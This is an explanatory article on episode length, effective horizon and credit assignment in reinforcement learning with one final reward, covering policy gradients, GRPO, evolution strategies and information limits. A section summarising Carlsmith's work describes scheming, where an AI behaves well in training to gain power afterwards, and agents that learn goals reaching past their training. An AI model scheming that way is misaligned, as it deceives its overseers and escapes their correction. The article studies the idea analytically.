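# Episode length and effective horizon in reinforcement learning with a single final reward

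## What is an episode, and what is an effective horizon?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer system to make a series of decisions. The system acts, receives a numerical score for the results, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Developers use these methods to train game-playing programs, robots, and language models that carry out long tasks such as writing software. On a long task, the only score may come at the end, when somebody can check the finished result. How far ahead the system learns to plan is distinct from how long the task lasts, though people often call both the "horizon".

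In the standard picture, which Murphy (2024) sets out in the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, an *agent* is the system that makes decisions, and the *environment* is whatever it acts on. At each step the agent receives an observation of the environment and picks an *action*. Its *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, usually by giving each possible action a probability. A *reward* is a number the agent receives after an action, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards.

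An *episode* is one attempt at a task, from a start state to an end state, after which the trainers normally reset the environment and begin again. A game of chess is an episode. Murphy contrasts episodic tasks with continual ones, in which the agent could keep interacting forever. An *outcome reward* scores only the final result of an episode, often as just pass or fail.

The most common way to train language models with such rewards is a *policy gradient* method, which makes actions more likely when they were followed by better results than expected. Every such method must address *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which earlier decisions caused a later reward.

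### A three-week project with one mark

Suppose a research agent works on a project for three weeks without a break. It takes one action a minute, such as reading a paper, editing a file or starting an experiment. That makes 21 × 24 × 60 = 30,240 actions. At the end a reviewer marks the project pass or fail, and the agent receives a reward of 1 or 0. All the earlier rewards are zero, so the expected sum of rewards under a policy π is just the probability that π earns a pass:

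$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{30{,}240} r_t\right]=P_{\pi}(\text{pass})$$

This is a perfectly good goal for training. It contains no hint, however, of which of the 30,240 actions earned the pass.

If the agent may hand in its work whenever it likes, the length of the episode varies from attempt to attempt. If the three weeks are fixed, the task is a finite-horizon problem. Chen, Ross and Youssef (2024) point out in *Finite-Sample Analysis of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* that the best policy then generally depends on the time. For example, a two-day experiment that is worth starting in the first week is pointless on the last afternoon, because it can't finish before the deadline.

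An episode can also extend beyond a single conversation. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long-running language-model agents, defines a session as a continuous period of interaction and notes that one episode may span several sessions if the system keeps its state in between. A three-week project would almost certainly need several sessions. At a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) per action, it would produce something like ten million tokens, and the software around the model would have to summarise old work and give the model the summary. The mark at the end would still cover the whole project.

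### Three lengths that can differ

The *nominal episode length* is how long the episode lasts, here 30,240 actions, or three weeks. The *effective horizon* is how long after an action its consequences still measurably affect the training update for that action. The *planning horizon* is how far ahead the trained agent takes consequences into account when it acts.

Suppose the research agent chooses a bad dataset in its first hour, and this ruins the main analysis on day 19. Both events fall within the episode. The effective horizon reaches from the first hour to day 19 only if the failed analysis, through its effect on the mark on day 21, noticeably changes how likely the agent is to choose such a dataset next time. The planning horizon reaches that far only if the agent chooses its dataset with the later analysis in mind.

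OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, is a case of an episode that outlasts most of the training signal. Games lasted 40 minutes on average, according to *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019), and the developers multiplied each reward by a discount factor of 1 − 1/6300 for every step of delay. Sixteen steps took 2.1 seconds, so an average game ran to about 18,000 steps. A victory at the end of it therefore counted, for an opening move, at less than 6% of its face value. The paper calls this discount factor very high, and by the standards of the field it was; even so, the opening moves answered mostly for what happened in the first half of the game. (The 16 steps have a different role, which is easy to misread. They are how far back training sent corrections through the network's memory. They did not limit how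 late a reward could arrive and still count.)

The same system shows that an agent can have long episodes but plan only a short way ahead. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that early in training, it preferred large group fights to gathering resources for later. It either won in under 20 minutes or fell behind and lost slowly, often after more than 45 minutes. The games were long enough for patience to help, but the agent had not yet learned to be patient. This evidence comes only from behaviour, and an agent that was just bad at gathering resources might also have fought early. Language-model agents have a comparable weakness. Chen, Wang and Qu write that on tasks lasting several hours, these agents lose track of earlier decisions or declare a half-finished job done. Some of this is probably a failure of memory rather than foresight.

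An agent can also plan beyond its effective horizon. Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, gives human evolution as an example. Evolution has been running for a few billion years, so it cannot have selected anyone for the effects of their actions a trillion years from now, but some people try to influence the future on that scale. Carlsmith also imagines an artificial agent whose trainers reward it for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. It might learn to want as many coins as possible over all time, since that goal could earn just as much reward in those ten minutes. Although the gold-coin agent is a thought experiment and evolution is only loosely like the training of a neural network, together they show that a short training signal does not guarantee short plans.

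### The intuitive episode and the incentivized episode

Carlsmith's essay is part of a longer report on "scheming", the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training in order to gain power afterwards. Schemers have goals that extend beyond the episode, so Carlsmith has to make clear where an episode ends. The essay identifies two concepts of an episode in use.

The *intuitive episode* is a natural-seeming unit of time that the trainers have chosen to call an episode, with a reward given at the end. It might be a game of chess, a conversation with a user, or one of the research agent's three-week projects. The *incentivized episode* is the span of time after an action over which training actively punishes the model for failing to optimize. If the model ignores consequences within this span, it loses reward and the updates push it to take them into account, but training does not correct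 it for ignoring later consequences.

The two very often coincide. The reward comes at the end of the unit, the environment resets, and nothing done in one attempt can affect the next. But calling something an episode does not make any of this true. Suppose the research agent's projects all draw on one shared library of code, which nobody resets. The agent could spend two days of one project improving tools that will only help with the next. The trainers still call each project an episode, but whether training encourages this sacrifice depends on details of the algorithm. Carlsmith's example is an agent that each day can either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues that Carlsmith cites, plain policy-gradient methods learn to take the point, while some other training methods can learn to give.

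Language models learn to predict text one token at a time, but this can also train them to prepare for later tokens. In a transformer, the network design behind these models, the computation at one token also feeds the predictions of later ones, so errors on later tokens adjust the earlier computation. It would therefore be wrong to label each prediction an episode and conclude that training never makes the model look beyond the next token.

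The incentivized episode may also be shorter than the intuitive one. If the research agent's trainers discount the final mark so steeply that the first week's actions get almost no credit, training hardly penalizes a first-week mistake that ruins the project in the third week. To identify the incentivized episode, one must examine how training computes its updates and, Carlsmith adds, run experiments.

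In every training process, the incentivized episode can be no longer than the training itself. If training starts on 1 January and stops on 1 July, the episode cannot exceed six months, because no update in that period could have depended on anything that happened later. Six months is long enough for eight of the three-week projects in a row. But only the first actions could in principle be trained on six months of consequences, since an action in mid-June has only a couple of weeks in which its consequences can change the model.

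Carlsmith's definition counts only ordinary cause and effect, in which the agent acts, the coins arrive, and the update then responds to the coins. A supervisor with good foresight might instead predict the coins and reward the action before they arrive. The definition excludes such cases because the update responds to a forecast.

Carlsmith introduces the incentivized episode as a unit of time beyond which we can know "by definition" that training does not directly pressure the model to care. A reader who replied to the essay thought this concept was confused and that there is no such unit. Suppose that trainers had superb tools for inspecting the inside of a network, and that they immediately rewarded any sign of caring about events ten years away. No update would depend on anything that happened in those ten years, yet the training would be aimed at producing ten-year goals. The reader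 suggested the name "incentivizing episode" instead, because a definition can settle which events drive the updates but not which goals the updates favour. A distant goal comes under positive pressure whenever models that do well within the episode are more likely to have it.

This objection succeeds against the wording of the definition. Carlsmith nearly grants it, saying that when a long-term goal earns more reward than a short-term one, it is more natural to say that training directly pressures the model towards the long-term goal. That is hard to reconcile with a definition based on the absence of direct pressure, and Carlsmith admits that making the definition precise might be tricky.

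The causal part of the idea still holds, and it is the part that matters for horizons. An event cannot affect a training update made before it happens, so that update cannot correct a wrong forecast of the event. If the reviewer passes a project because it looks likely to be useful next year, and it turns out to be useless, the model has already learned from the pass. Carlsmith notes elsewhere in the report that a supervisor who judges that some behaviour will make a company successful in three years may be unable to tell whether it will also do a lot of harm, whereas a reward given after three years could take the harm into account. The incentivized episode is therefore best read as a limit on which consequences can correct the agent, and it does not limit what the agent comes to want.

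The effective horizon uses the same causal idea but also requires the influence to be large enough to distinguish. The mark on day 21 can in principle affect the update to the research agent's first action, so the incentivized episode covers all three weeks. But if that action's influence on the mark is too small to distinguish from the influences of the other 30,239 actions, the effective horizon is shorter than three weeks.

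### Other meanings of "effective horizon"

Papers use "effective horizon" and similar terms for several other quantities, so values from different papers often cannot be compared.

- With discounted rewards, the usual meaning is 1/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor; Chen, Ross and Youssef use it in this sense for tasks that never end.
- For undiscounted tasks that do end, the same three authors apply the term to the longest expected time until the end, over all starting states and all policies.
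- The ε-effective horizon, which *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines and *AIXIjs* (2017) credits to Lattimore and Hutter, is the stretch of future that holds all but a fraction ε of the discount's total weight (459 steps for γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, where 1/(1−γ) gives 100).
- The "optimal effective planning horizon" in *POMRL* (2022) is 1/(1−γ) for whichever γ does the least damage when an agent plans with an inaccurate model of its environment.
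- The "horizon length" h in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) fixes the discount by γ = 1 − 2/(h+1), which makes h roughly twice 1/(1−γ).
- For Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, it is a property of the environment, roughly the number of steps an agent must search ahead to find its next best action if it judges everything further off by random play.
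- Ajeya Cotra's "effective horizon length", from a 2020 forecasting report that the AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes, is the amount of data a model must process to tell whether a small change to it helps or hurts.

The "time horizon" that often appears in news about AI progress is different from both episode length and effective horizon. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, defines it as the amount of serial human labour that a system can replace with a 50% success rate. AI systems usually work much faster than people, so one with a time horizon of three weeks might finish a job that takes a person three weeks in a day. Its training might never have included an episode longer than an hour.

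## What does one reward at the end tell the learner about each decision?

The three-week research project ends with a mark of 1 or 0, which holds at most one bit of information. A policy gradient method uses that mark to adjust the probabilities of all 30,240 actions, giving each the same credit. This is correct on average, but the averaging can take a very large number of attempts.

### Deriving the update

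Let θ stand for the parameters of the agent's network, the numbers that training adjusts. A rollout τ is the recorded sequence of states s and actions a from one attempt. Its probability multiplies the policy's choices by the environment's responses:

$$p_\theta(\tau)=p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The expected reward J(θ) is the sum of p_θ(τ)R(τ) over all possible rollouts, where R(τ) is the final mark. The identity ∇p = p∇log p turns the gradient of this sum back into an average over attempts. Taking the logarithm also turns the product into a sum, and the environment's factors drop out because they do not depend on θ:

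$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

Each term ∇log π(a_t | s_t) is the direction in which to move the parameters so that action a_t becomes more likely in situation s_t. Practitioners also subtract a *baseline* b, usually the average mark, from the reward. This leaves the expected update unchanged, because the probabilities of the available actions always sum to one and a constant push on all of them cancels. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ESOpt*, write the resulting estimate from a single attempt as

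$$\hat g=(R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The factor R − b is outside the sum, so every action in the attempt has the same multiplier. The choice of dataset in the first hour gets as much credit as the last spelling correction on day 21. If half of all projects pass, b is 0.5, and a pass makes each of the 30,240 actions somewhat more likely, including the mistakes, while a fail makes them all less likely.

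This looks too crude to work. But consider what happens to one action over many attempts. Everything that follows it varies from attempt to attempt, and averaging over those continuations replaces the mark R with the probability of a pass given that action. The average update for step t is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[A(s_t,a_t)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\big]$$

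where the *advantage* A(s_t, a_t) is the probability of a pass after taking a_t in s_t, minus the agent's average probability of a pass from s_t. So each action ends up, on average, with the credit it deserves.

Suppose the agent picks dataset A or dataset B with equal probability, and projects pass 60% of the time with A and 40% with B. The average of R − b is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1 after choosing A and −0.1 after choosing B. The agent also picks one of two fonts for its report, and the reviewer does not care which. In any single passing project, the font choice gets the same +0.5 as the dataset choice, but over many projects the average for each font approaches zero.

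### GRPO gives every token the same credit

Developers of language models often use a version of this update called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model makes G attempts at the same task, and the group supplies the baseline. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) gives the formula for a reward at the end of each attempt:

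$$\hat A_{i,t}=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

The left side has an index t for the token, but the right side does not, so every token in a project gets the same advantage. If 4 of 16 projects pass and each project has ten million tokens, all ten million tokens in a passing project get an advantage of +1.73, and all ten million in a failing one get −0.58.

Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the estimate is unbiased if each attempt's baseline is the average of the *other* attempts, since that average cannot depend on the actions under evaluation. GRPO includes the attempt's own mark in the mean, which only scales the numerator by (G − 1)/G, or 15/16 here. With pass-or-fail marks, dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of a task's update but not its average direction. Some implementations also divide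 an attempt's contribution by its length, as in Lambert's per-token formula, and this does distort the average direction. A token in a failed project of twenty million tokens then contributes half as much to the update as a token in a failed project of ten million.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, object to GRPO's baseline as well as its uniform credit. The baseline is the average result from the start of the task, and it stays the same throughout the attempt. Suppose a quarter of projects pass, but by day 20 this one is nearly finished and has a 95% chance of passing. A pass on day 21 is then largely expected, yet the last day's actions get the full +1.73. By the argument above, this does not bias the update, but it adds a large, pointless push toward whatever the agent happened to do that day, and only more attempts will cancel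 it. A critic could supply a baseline that changes with the project's chance of passing.

### How many episodes it takes to see one decision

How many attempts does the cancelling take? Suppose again that half of all projects pass and that the agent chooses between datasets A and B with equal probability. Let Δ be the difference between the two pass rates. After n projects, about n/2 have used each dataset, and the standard error of the observed difference is

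$$\text{SE}\approx\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n/2}+\frac{0.25}{n/2}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}$$

For Δ to be two standard errors, n must be about 4/Δ². That means 25 projects if the better dataset raises the pass rate by 40 percentage points, and 10,000 if it raises it by 2 points. Even then, the worse dataset will appear better about 2% of the time.

A policy gradient method doesn't make this comparison explicitly, but the same arithmetic applies to its updates. If a single parameter sets the preference between A and B, each project moves it up or down by ¼ (in units of the step size), and the average movement is Δ/4. After n projects, the useful part of the total movement is nΔ/4 and the random part is about √n/4. The useful part is twice the random part when n = 4/Δ².

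The calculation assumes the favorable case, in which the agent tries both options equally often. If the agent picks the good dataset in only 1 project out of 100, the number of projects needed rises from 25 to about 630.

Now suppose that many decisions matter. A pass-or-fail mark with even odds has a variance of ¼. An even choice worth Δ accounts for Δ²/4 of that, which is a share of Δ². (The variance in expected outcome across the available actions is also how *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how much a decision matters.) The shares of independent decisions cannot add up to more than 1. If T decisions share the outcome equally, then

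$$T\Delta^2\le 1,\qquad \Delta\le\frac{1}{\sqrt T},\qquad n\approx\frac{4}{\Delta^2}\ge 4T$$

The number of episodes needed therefore grows at least in proportion to the number of decisions. For the research agent, 30,240 equally important decisions could each shift the pass rate by at most 0.6 percentage points, and it would take at least 121,000 projects to see their effects. If a project passes when more than half of its decisions are right, it takes about 190,000 projects, which is fairly close to the minimum. The same projects can be used to estimate the effects of all the decisions, so these totals don't have to be multiplied by 30,240.

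The limit can also be far too optimistic. Suppose a project passes only if its dataset suits its method of analysis, and the agent chooses both at random. Neither choice alone changes the pass rate, so Δ is zero for each, even though the two together determine whether the project passes. Learning can begin only after the agent has, by chance, come to favor one dataset or one method.

### Distance in time does not weaken credit by itself

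4/Δ² doesn't depend on the time between the decision and the reward. Without discounting, a choice in the first hour and a choice in the last hour need the same number of projects if both are worth the same Δ. That number depends on how much of the variation in outcomes the decision explains. If a dataset ruins the project 40% of the time, the effect of choosing it is easy to learn, even when the reward comes three weeks later. The benefit of a slightly clearer way of naming files might never be detectable, even if the agent adopts it the day before the deadline. The effective horizon in this kind of training therefore varies from one decision to the next, and can range from almost nothing to the whole project.

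The timing of a decision matters indirectly, because Δ depends on what the agent does afterwards. If the agent usually notices a bad dataset on day 2 and replaces it, the first choice has little effect on the mark and correctly gets little credit. If the agent is so poor at analysis that it wastes good data, choosing good data doesn't help either, and the training signal for that choice appears only after the agent's analysis has improved. Many early decisions probably have a small Δ, because more later steps can repair or waste their effects.

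Longer episodes also add noise. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) covers the case where no single action correlates strongly with the outcome. The policy gradient is then a sum of T nearly uncorrelated terms, and its variance grows almost linearly with T. If the agent stored each decision in a separate table entry, noise from the other actions would affect only their own entries, and the dataset choice would still need only 25 projects. A neural network uses many of the same parameters for all its decisions, so noise from the 30,239 other actions also disturbs the parameters that govern the dataset choice. The size of the disturbance depends on how similarly the network represents the different situations.

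### When every attempt fails

All of this assumed that about half the attempts pass, which tends not to be true of long tasks. Suppose a task has 500 necessary steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. Its chance of completing them all is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so a group of 16 attempts contains no success about 90% of the time. In those groups, every mark equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero and GRPO makes no update for that task. The group would need about 105 attempts for an even chance of at least one success.

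When one attempt out of 16 passes, its actions get an advantage of +3.87 and those of the 15 failures get −0.26. Each failed attempt contains about 5 mistakes and 495 correct steps, and GRPO pushes down the probability of all 500. The updates are still right on average, since the correct steps also appear in the rare success, but there are few successes to average over.

Small changes in per-step reliability greatly change the pass rate. At 99.9% per step, the same agent would pass 61% of the time, and almost every group would contain both passes and fails. To pass half the time on a project with 30,240 necessary steps, it could make only one fatal mistake in about 44,000 steps. Real projects require less reliability than this because an agent can find and repair many of its errors. Still, whether training on a long task can start at all depends heavily on how reliable the agent already is.

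*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the tasks that a model almost never solves the "dead zone". If GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the signal's strength is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, so it is greatest when half the attempts pass. At a pass rate of 0.7%, the signal is nearly 40 times weaker than at that peak. In the paper's experiments on hard reasoning problems, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% within 16 attempts. The paper proposes giving the model the beginning of a known solution, which shortens the part it must get right.

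Groups without a signal are common even on short tasks. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) used solve rates from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that had tried each of 215,608 mathematics problems 64 times. With groups of 8 attempts, 44% of the problems would produce no GRPO gradient, and 17% would still produce none with groups of 64. Both figures include problems where every attempt succeeds, which give no signal for the same reason.

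*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proves that when tasks vary in difficulty, groups with identical marks are at least as common as they would be if every task had the average pass rate, because easy tasks produce all-pass groups and hard ones all-fail groups. These groups give no signal, and they made up 69% of 800 logged groups of 4 attempts. If attempts are scored against a fixed reference instead of the group's mean, an all-fail group still pushes the model away from its failed attempts. In the paper's tests on grade-school word problems, this raised accuracy from 28.4% to 73.8% with groups of 4. With groups of 8 the gap was much smaller, 81.7% against 85.8%, so the fix mostly helps when groups are too small. It would probably help less on the 500-step task, where an all-fail group would make 495 correct steps less likely for every 5 mistakes.

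*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between a model's performance and the share of problems on which all its attempts fail. This correlation is weak evidence that the lack of a learning signal on those problems causes poor performance, since a weaker model will fail more problems anyway.

### Evolution strategies

The noise in a policy gradient grows with episode length because the agent makes a separate random choice at every step. Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI revived an older family of methods, *evolution strategies*, which make one random choice per episode. The trainer adds a small random perturbation ε to all the network's parameters, runs a whole episode with the altered network and records the total score F. After n such episodes, the parameters move towards the perturbations that scored well:

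$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i\,\epsilon_i$$

Here σ sets the size of the perturbations and α the size of the step. The update contains no sum over actions. Under the same assumption of weak correlation, and if both methods explore about equally, the variances compare as follows:

$$\text{Var}[\hat g_{\text{PG}}]\approx\text{Var}[R]\;\text{Var}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]\propto T,\qquad \text{Var}[\hat g_{\text{ES}}]\approx\text{Var}[R]\;\text{Var}\Big[\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\Big]$$

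The second expression does not depend explicitly on T, but both expressions contain Var[R], so evolution strategies do not reduce randomness in the final reward itself.

*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives encouraging but limited evidence for this. It reports training agents to play the Atari game Pong, with some acting on every frame and others only on every second, third or fourth. Every version learned in around 100 updates, even though the number of decisions in a game varied fourfold. Across 51 Atari games, evolution strategies beat A3C, a policy gradient method with a critic, on 23 and lost on 28, but they used roughly three times as many frames of play as A3C. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring anything, evolution strategies scored zero and A3C did barely better. Evolution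 strategies learn by moving towards perturbations that score well, so they cannot improve if no perturbation ever succeeds.

The method also replaces one difficulty with another, because each random perturbation tests only one direction in a space with as many dimensions as the network has parameters. Salimans and colleagues cite theory that, for general problems, the number of steps needed grows linearly with the number of dimensions, though they argue that the problem's intrinsic difficulty matters more than the parameter count. The approach looked hopeless for language models, which have billions of parameters.

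In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies to fine-tune every parameter of models with up to 8 billion parameters, with only 30 perturbed copies per update. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters reached 66.8% accuracy, compared with about 54% for GRPO and 55% for PPO, a related method with a critic. One explanation for why so few copies were enough is that only a few directions in a pre-trained model's parameter space have much effect on the result. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) attributes this explanation to Liang and colleagues.

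Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same evolution-strategies code but found that GRPO scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, usually by 3 or 4 points. For the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on Countdown, Qiu and colleagues had measured 37.3% for evolution strategies and at most 14.8% for GRPO. Abdi and colleagues measured 53.0% for evolution strategies and 56.4% for GRPO. Much of the advantage that Qiu and colleagues reported therefore seems to come from a weak GRPO baseline, perhaps because of differences in settings or implementation.

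As training on Countdown continued, the model trained with evolution strategies lost about 10% of its accuracy on an unrelated test of common sense, even after its Countdown score had levelled off. The GRPO model's accuracy on that test stayed stable. After 500 updates, evolution strategies had moved the parameters about 1,000 times as far as GRPO and had changed nearly all of them, whereas GRPO left around 95% almost untouched. A method that ignores which actions occurred cannot confine its changes to the parameters that produced those actions.

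The computation needed for evolution strategies is becoming less of an obstacle. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) built the perturbations from much smaller matrices, which made training with large populations about a hundred times faster. With the same hardware and time, this method reached 35% on Countdown, compared with 23% for GRPO. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) then halved the number of evaluations per perturbation and improved on that method in 11 of 14 settings, with models of up to 14 billion parameters.

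Countdown needs only one response, so none of this tests whether evolution strategies work better on long episodes. Zheng and colleagues tested that directly with Sudoku puzzles that had 5, 10 or 15 empty cells. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model filled at most one cell per turn and got a reward only for a complete solution.

| Success rate | 5 cells | 10 cells | 15 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64% | 31% | 10% |
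| PPO | 91% | 56% | 0% |
| GRPO (better of two settings) | 85% | 68% | 41% |
| Evolution strategies | 90% | 63% | 53% |

The order changes with length as the variance argument predicts. But the evaluation set had only 32 puzzles, so evolution strategies' 12.5-point lead at 15 cells amounts to four puzzles. The lead also depends on gradually shrinking the perturbations during training. With constant-size perturbations, evolution strategies scored 43%, about level with GRPO.

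Group size may also explain part of the result. GRPO used 8 attempts per group and evolution strategies used 32 perturbed models, with similar total compute. If the untrained model had the same 10% chance on every 15-cell puzzle, all 8 attempts in a group would fail about 40% of the time. Cutting the evolution strategies' population to 8, with perturbations of constant size, left the 4-billion-parameter model at about 3%, worse than before training. A 9-billion-parameter model ended at 30% with a population of either 8 or 16, so stronger models may need fewer perturbed models.

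Fifteen turns is also far fewer than 30,240. For three-week projects, an evolution strategy with a population of 30 would need 30 complete projects for each update. It would use only the final reward from each and discard the rest of the record, including any sign of which decision went wrong. If all 30 failed, the normalised scores would all be zero, as in GRPO.

*Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) describes a hybrid method. Each perturbed copy of the model makes one attempt, and the trainer uses GRPO-style advantages to make the tokens of the better attempts more likely. The attempts differ partly because their parameters differ, as in evolution strategies. But the update still sums over all the tokens of an attempt and gives each token the same advantage.

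## How much can be learned when each episode takes weeks?

Policy gradients and evolution strategies use the final mark differently, but neither can get more out of the mark than it contains. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. If projects pass with probability p, a pass-or-fail mark carries on average

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\ \text{bits}$$

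A pass/fail mark gives the most information on average, 1 bit, when half of all projects pass. At a 1% pass rate, the average is only about 0.08 bits. A pass would give 6.6 bits because it is so unlikely, but 99 marks out of 100 are expected failures, which give almost none. The average is also about 0.08 bits at a 99% pass rate, so a trainer trying to make a good agent more reliable gets as little information from each mark as one whose agent nearly always fails.

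### Information per token

Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with pre-training, the first stage of building a language model. In pre-training, the model learns to predict each next token in an enormous body of text, and every prediction can be checked against the actual token.

Models have vocabularies of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, so specifying one token takes about 16 bits, which is the most a new model can learn from it. This falls to about 11 bits once the model knows how common each token is, and Ord estimates that it falls to about 3 once the model can also use the preceding text. As a check, Ord assumes that GPT-4 has 10¹² parameters, which could store about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and was trained on 10¹³ tokens. That is enough capacity for 3 bits per token, but it doesn't prove that the model learned that much.

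For outcome rewards, the estimate depends on how many tokens an attempt takes, which companies rarely publish. For reasoning models, Ord starts from DeepSeek-R1, which used about 12,000 tokens per competition mathematics problem in its first version and 23,000 in a later one. For agents, Ord starts from METR's tests of OpenAI's o3, where the model succeeded half the time on tasks that take people an hour and a half. METR allowed it about 16 million tokens per task, including everything it read, and Ord guesses that about 1 million of them were output. The last row below applies the same arithmetic to the three-week research project.

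| Kind of training | Tokens per signal | Most the model can learn per token |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, at the start | 1 | 16 bits |
| Pre-training, most of the way | 1 | about 3 bits |
| Outcome reward, reasoning problems | over 10,000 | 0.0001 bits |
| Outcome reward, agent tasks | about 1,000,000 | 0.000001 bits |
| Outcome reward, three-week project | about 10,000,000 | 0.0000001 bits |

Ord quotes the writer Steve Newman on training models to run month-long projects: "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to make ..."

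*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) gives the argument some support, though it studied a different question. It tested low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original parameters unchanged. The company reasoned that a policy gradient provides a roughly fixed number of bits per episode, however long the episode is, while the number from supervised learning grows with the number of tokens. At one bit per attempt, 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each would provide at most 320,000 bits. The smallest possible add-on for a model with 8 billion parameters has about 3 million parameters, which should be plenty. Training it worked as well as training all 8 billion. In supervised learning, small add-ons fell behind once the data exceeded their capacity.

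By the same count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained to reason by reinforcement learning without worked examples, received at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte, from 5.3 million episodes. The LoRA result is consistent with the information argument but doesn't establish it. A small add-on might also be enough because the pre-trained model already had most of the ability.

### What one bit can buy

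Ord stresses that all of these figures are upper bounds, and a model may learn much less in either kind of training. Some bits are also more useful than others. Knowing whether a task succeeded is nearly always useful, but much of what a model learns in pre-training is not, such as the exact wording of a comment on a discussion board.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, gives this difference as the main reason outcome rewards work at all. As few as ten updates often produce strong gains, which the essay considers basically impossible in pre-training. It also notes that training a model to predict its own successful attempts token by token gives far more bits per attempt than a policy gradient, yet works less well. The essay's explanation is that next-token prediction provides information about every word, including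 the many that didn't affect the outcome, while an outcome reward provides information only about success.

The essay goes too far in calling that single bit "all signal". Suppose one of two datasets gives a 60% pass rate and the other 40%, and the learner doesn't know which is which. The mark from one project then gives 1 − H(0.6) = 0.029 bits of information about which dataset is better. The rest depends on everything else that happened in the project, including luck.

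Both authors expect outcome rewards to improve a model in a narrow way. Ord guesses that reinforcement learning gives models deep skill in the tasks companies choose to train on, but less of the unplanned improvement on other tasks that pre-training used to bring. The essay adds that the method needs a strong starting model, because it can make only changes that take few bits to specify, and so could not teach a language from scratch. This is why developers increasingly add *mid-training*, in which the model first learns to predict text that resembles the work it will later do as an agent. A company that wanted to train on three-week projects would presumably do a lot of mid-training first, so that a fair share of the projects passed.

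### One habit, hundreds of decisions

Newman treats a month of work as one thing to learn from, while the earlier estimate of 121,000 projects was based on learning each of 30,240 actions separately. Many of those actions repeat the same decision. For example, a research agent decides hundreds of times per project whether to run a test after editing a file, and its neural network uses largely the same parameters each time.

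Suppose a decision recurs k times in each project, one parameter governs all k occurrences, and each occurrence changes the pass rate by Δ. Every project now moves that parameter k times. The useful part of the movement grows in proportion to k, but the random part grows only with √k, because random movements partly cancel. After n projects the useful part is nkΔ/4 and the random part about √(nk)/4, so the useful part is twice as large when

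$$n\approx\frac{4}{k\,\Delta^2}$$

Recurrence therefore divides the number of projects needed by k. If the 30,240 actions consist of 100 kinds of decision, each recurring about 300 times and all equally important, the minimum falls from 121,000 projects to about 400. This is still within the information limit, because 400 marks provide at most 400 bits, and choosing between a good and a bad version of each of the 100 kinds of decision takes 100 bits.

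The saving applies to habits that the agent exercises often. The agent chooses its research question once per project, so k is 1, and training can improve that choice quickly only if it has a large effect on the mark. The choice of dataset is similar. Much of long-range planning consists of such rare decisions, so a few hundred long episodes would probably teach careful working habits well before good strategy. The calculation also assumes that the network represents the 300 occurrences as the same kind of situation. If it represents them as unrelated, the saving disappears.

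### Graded marks

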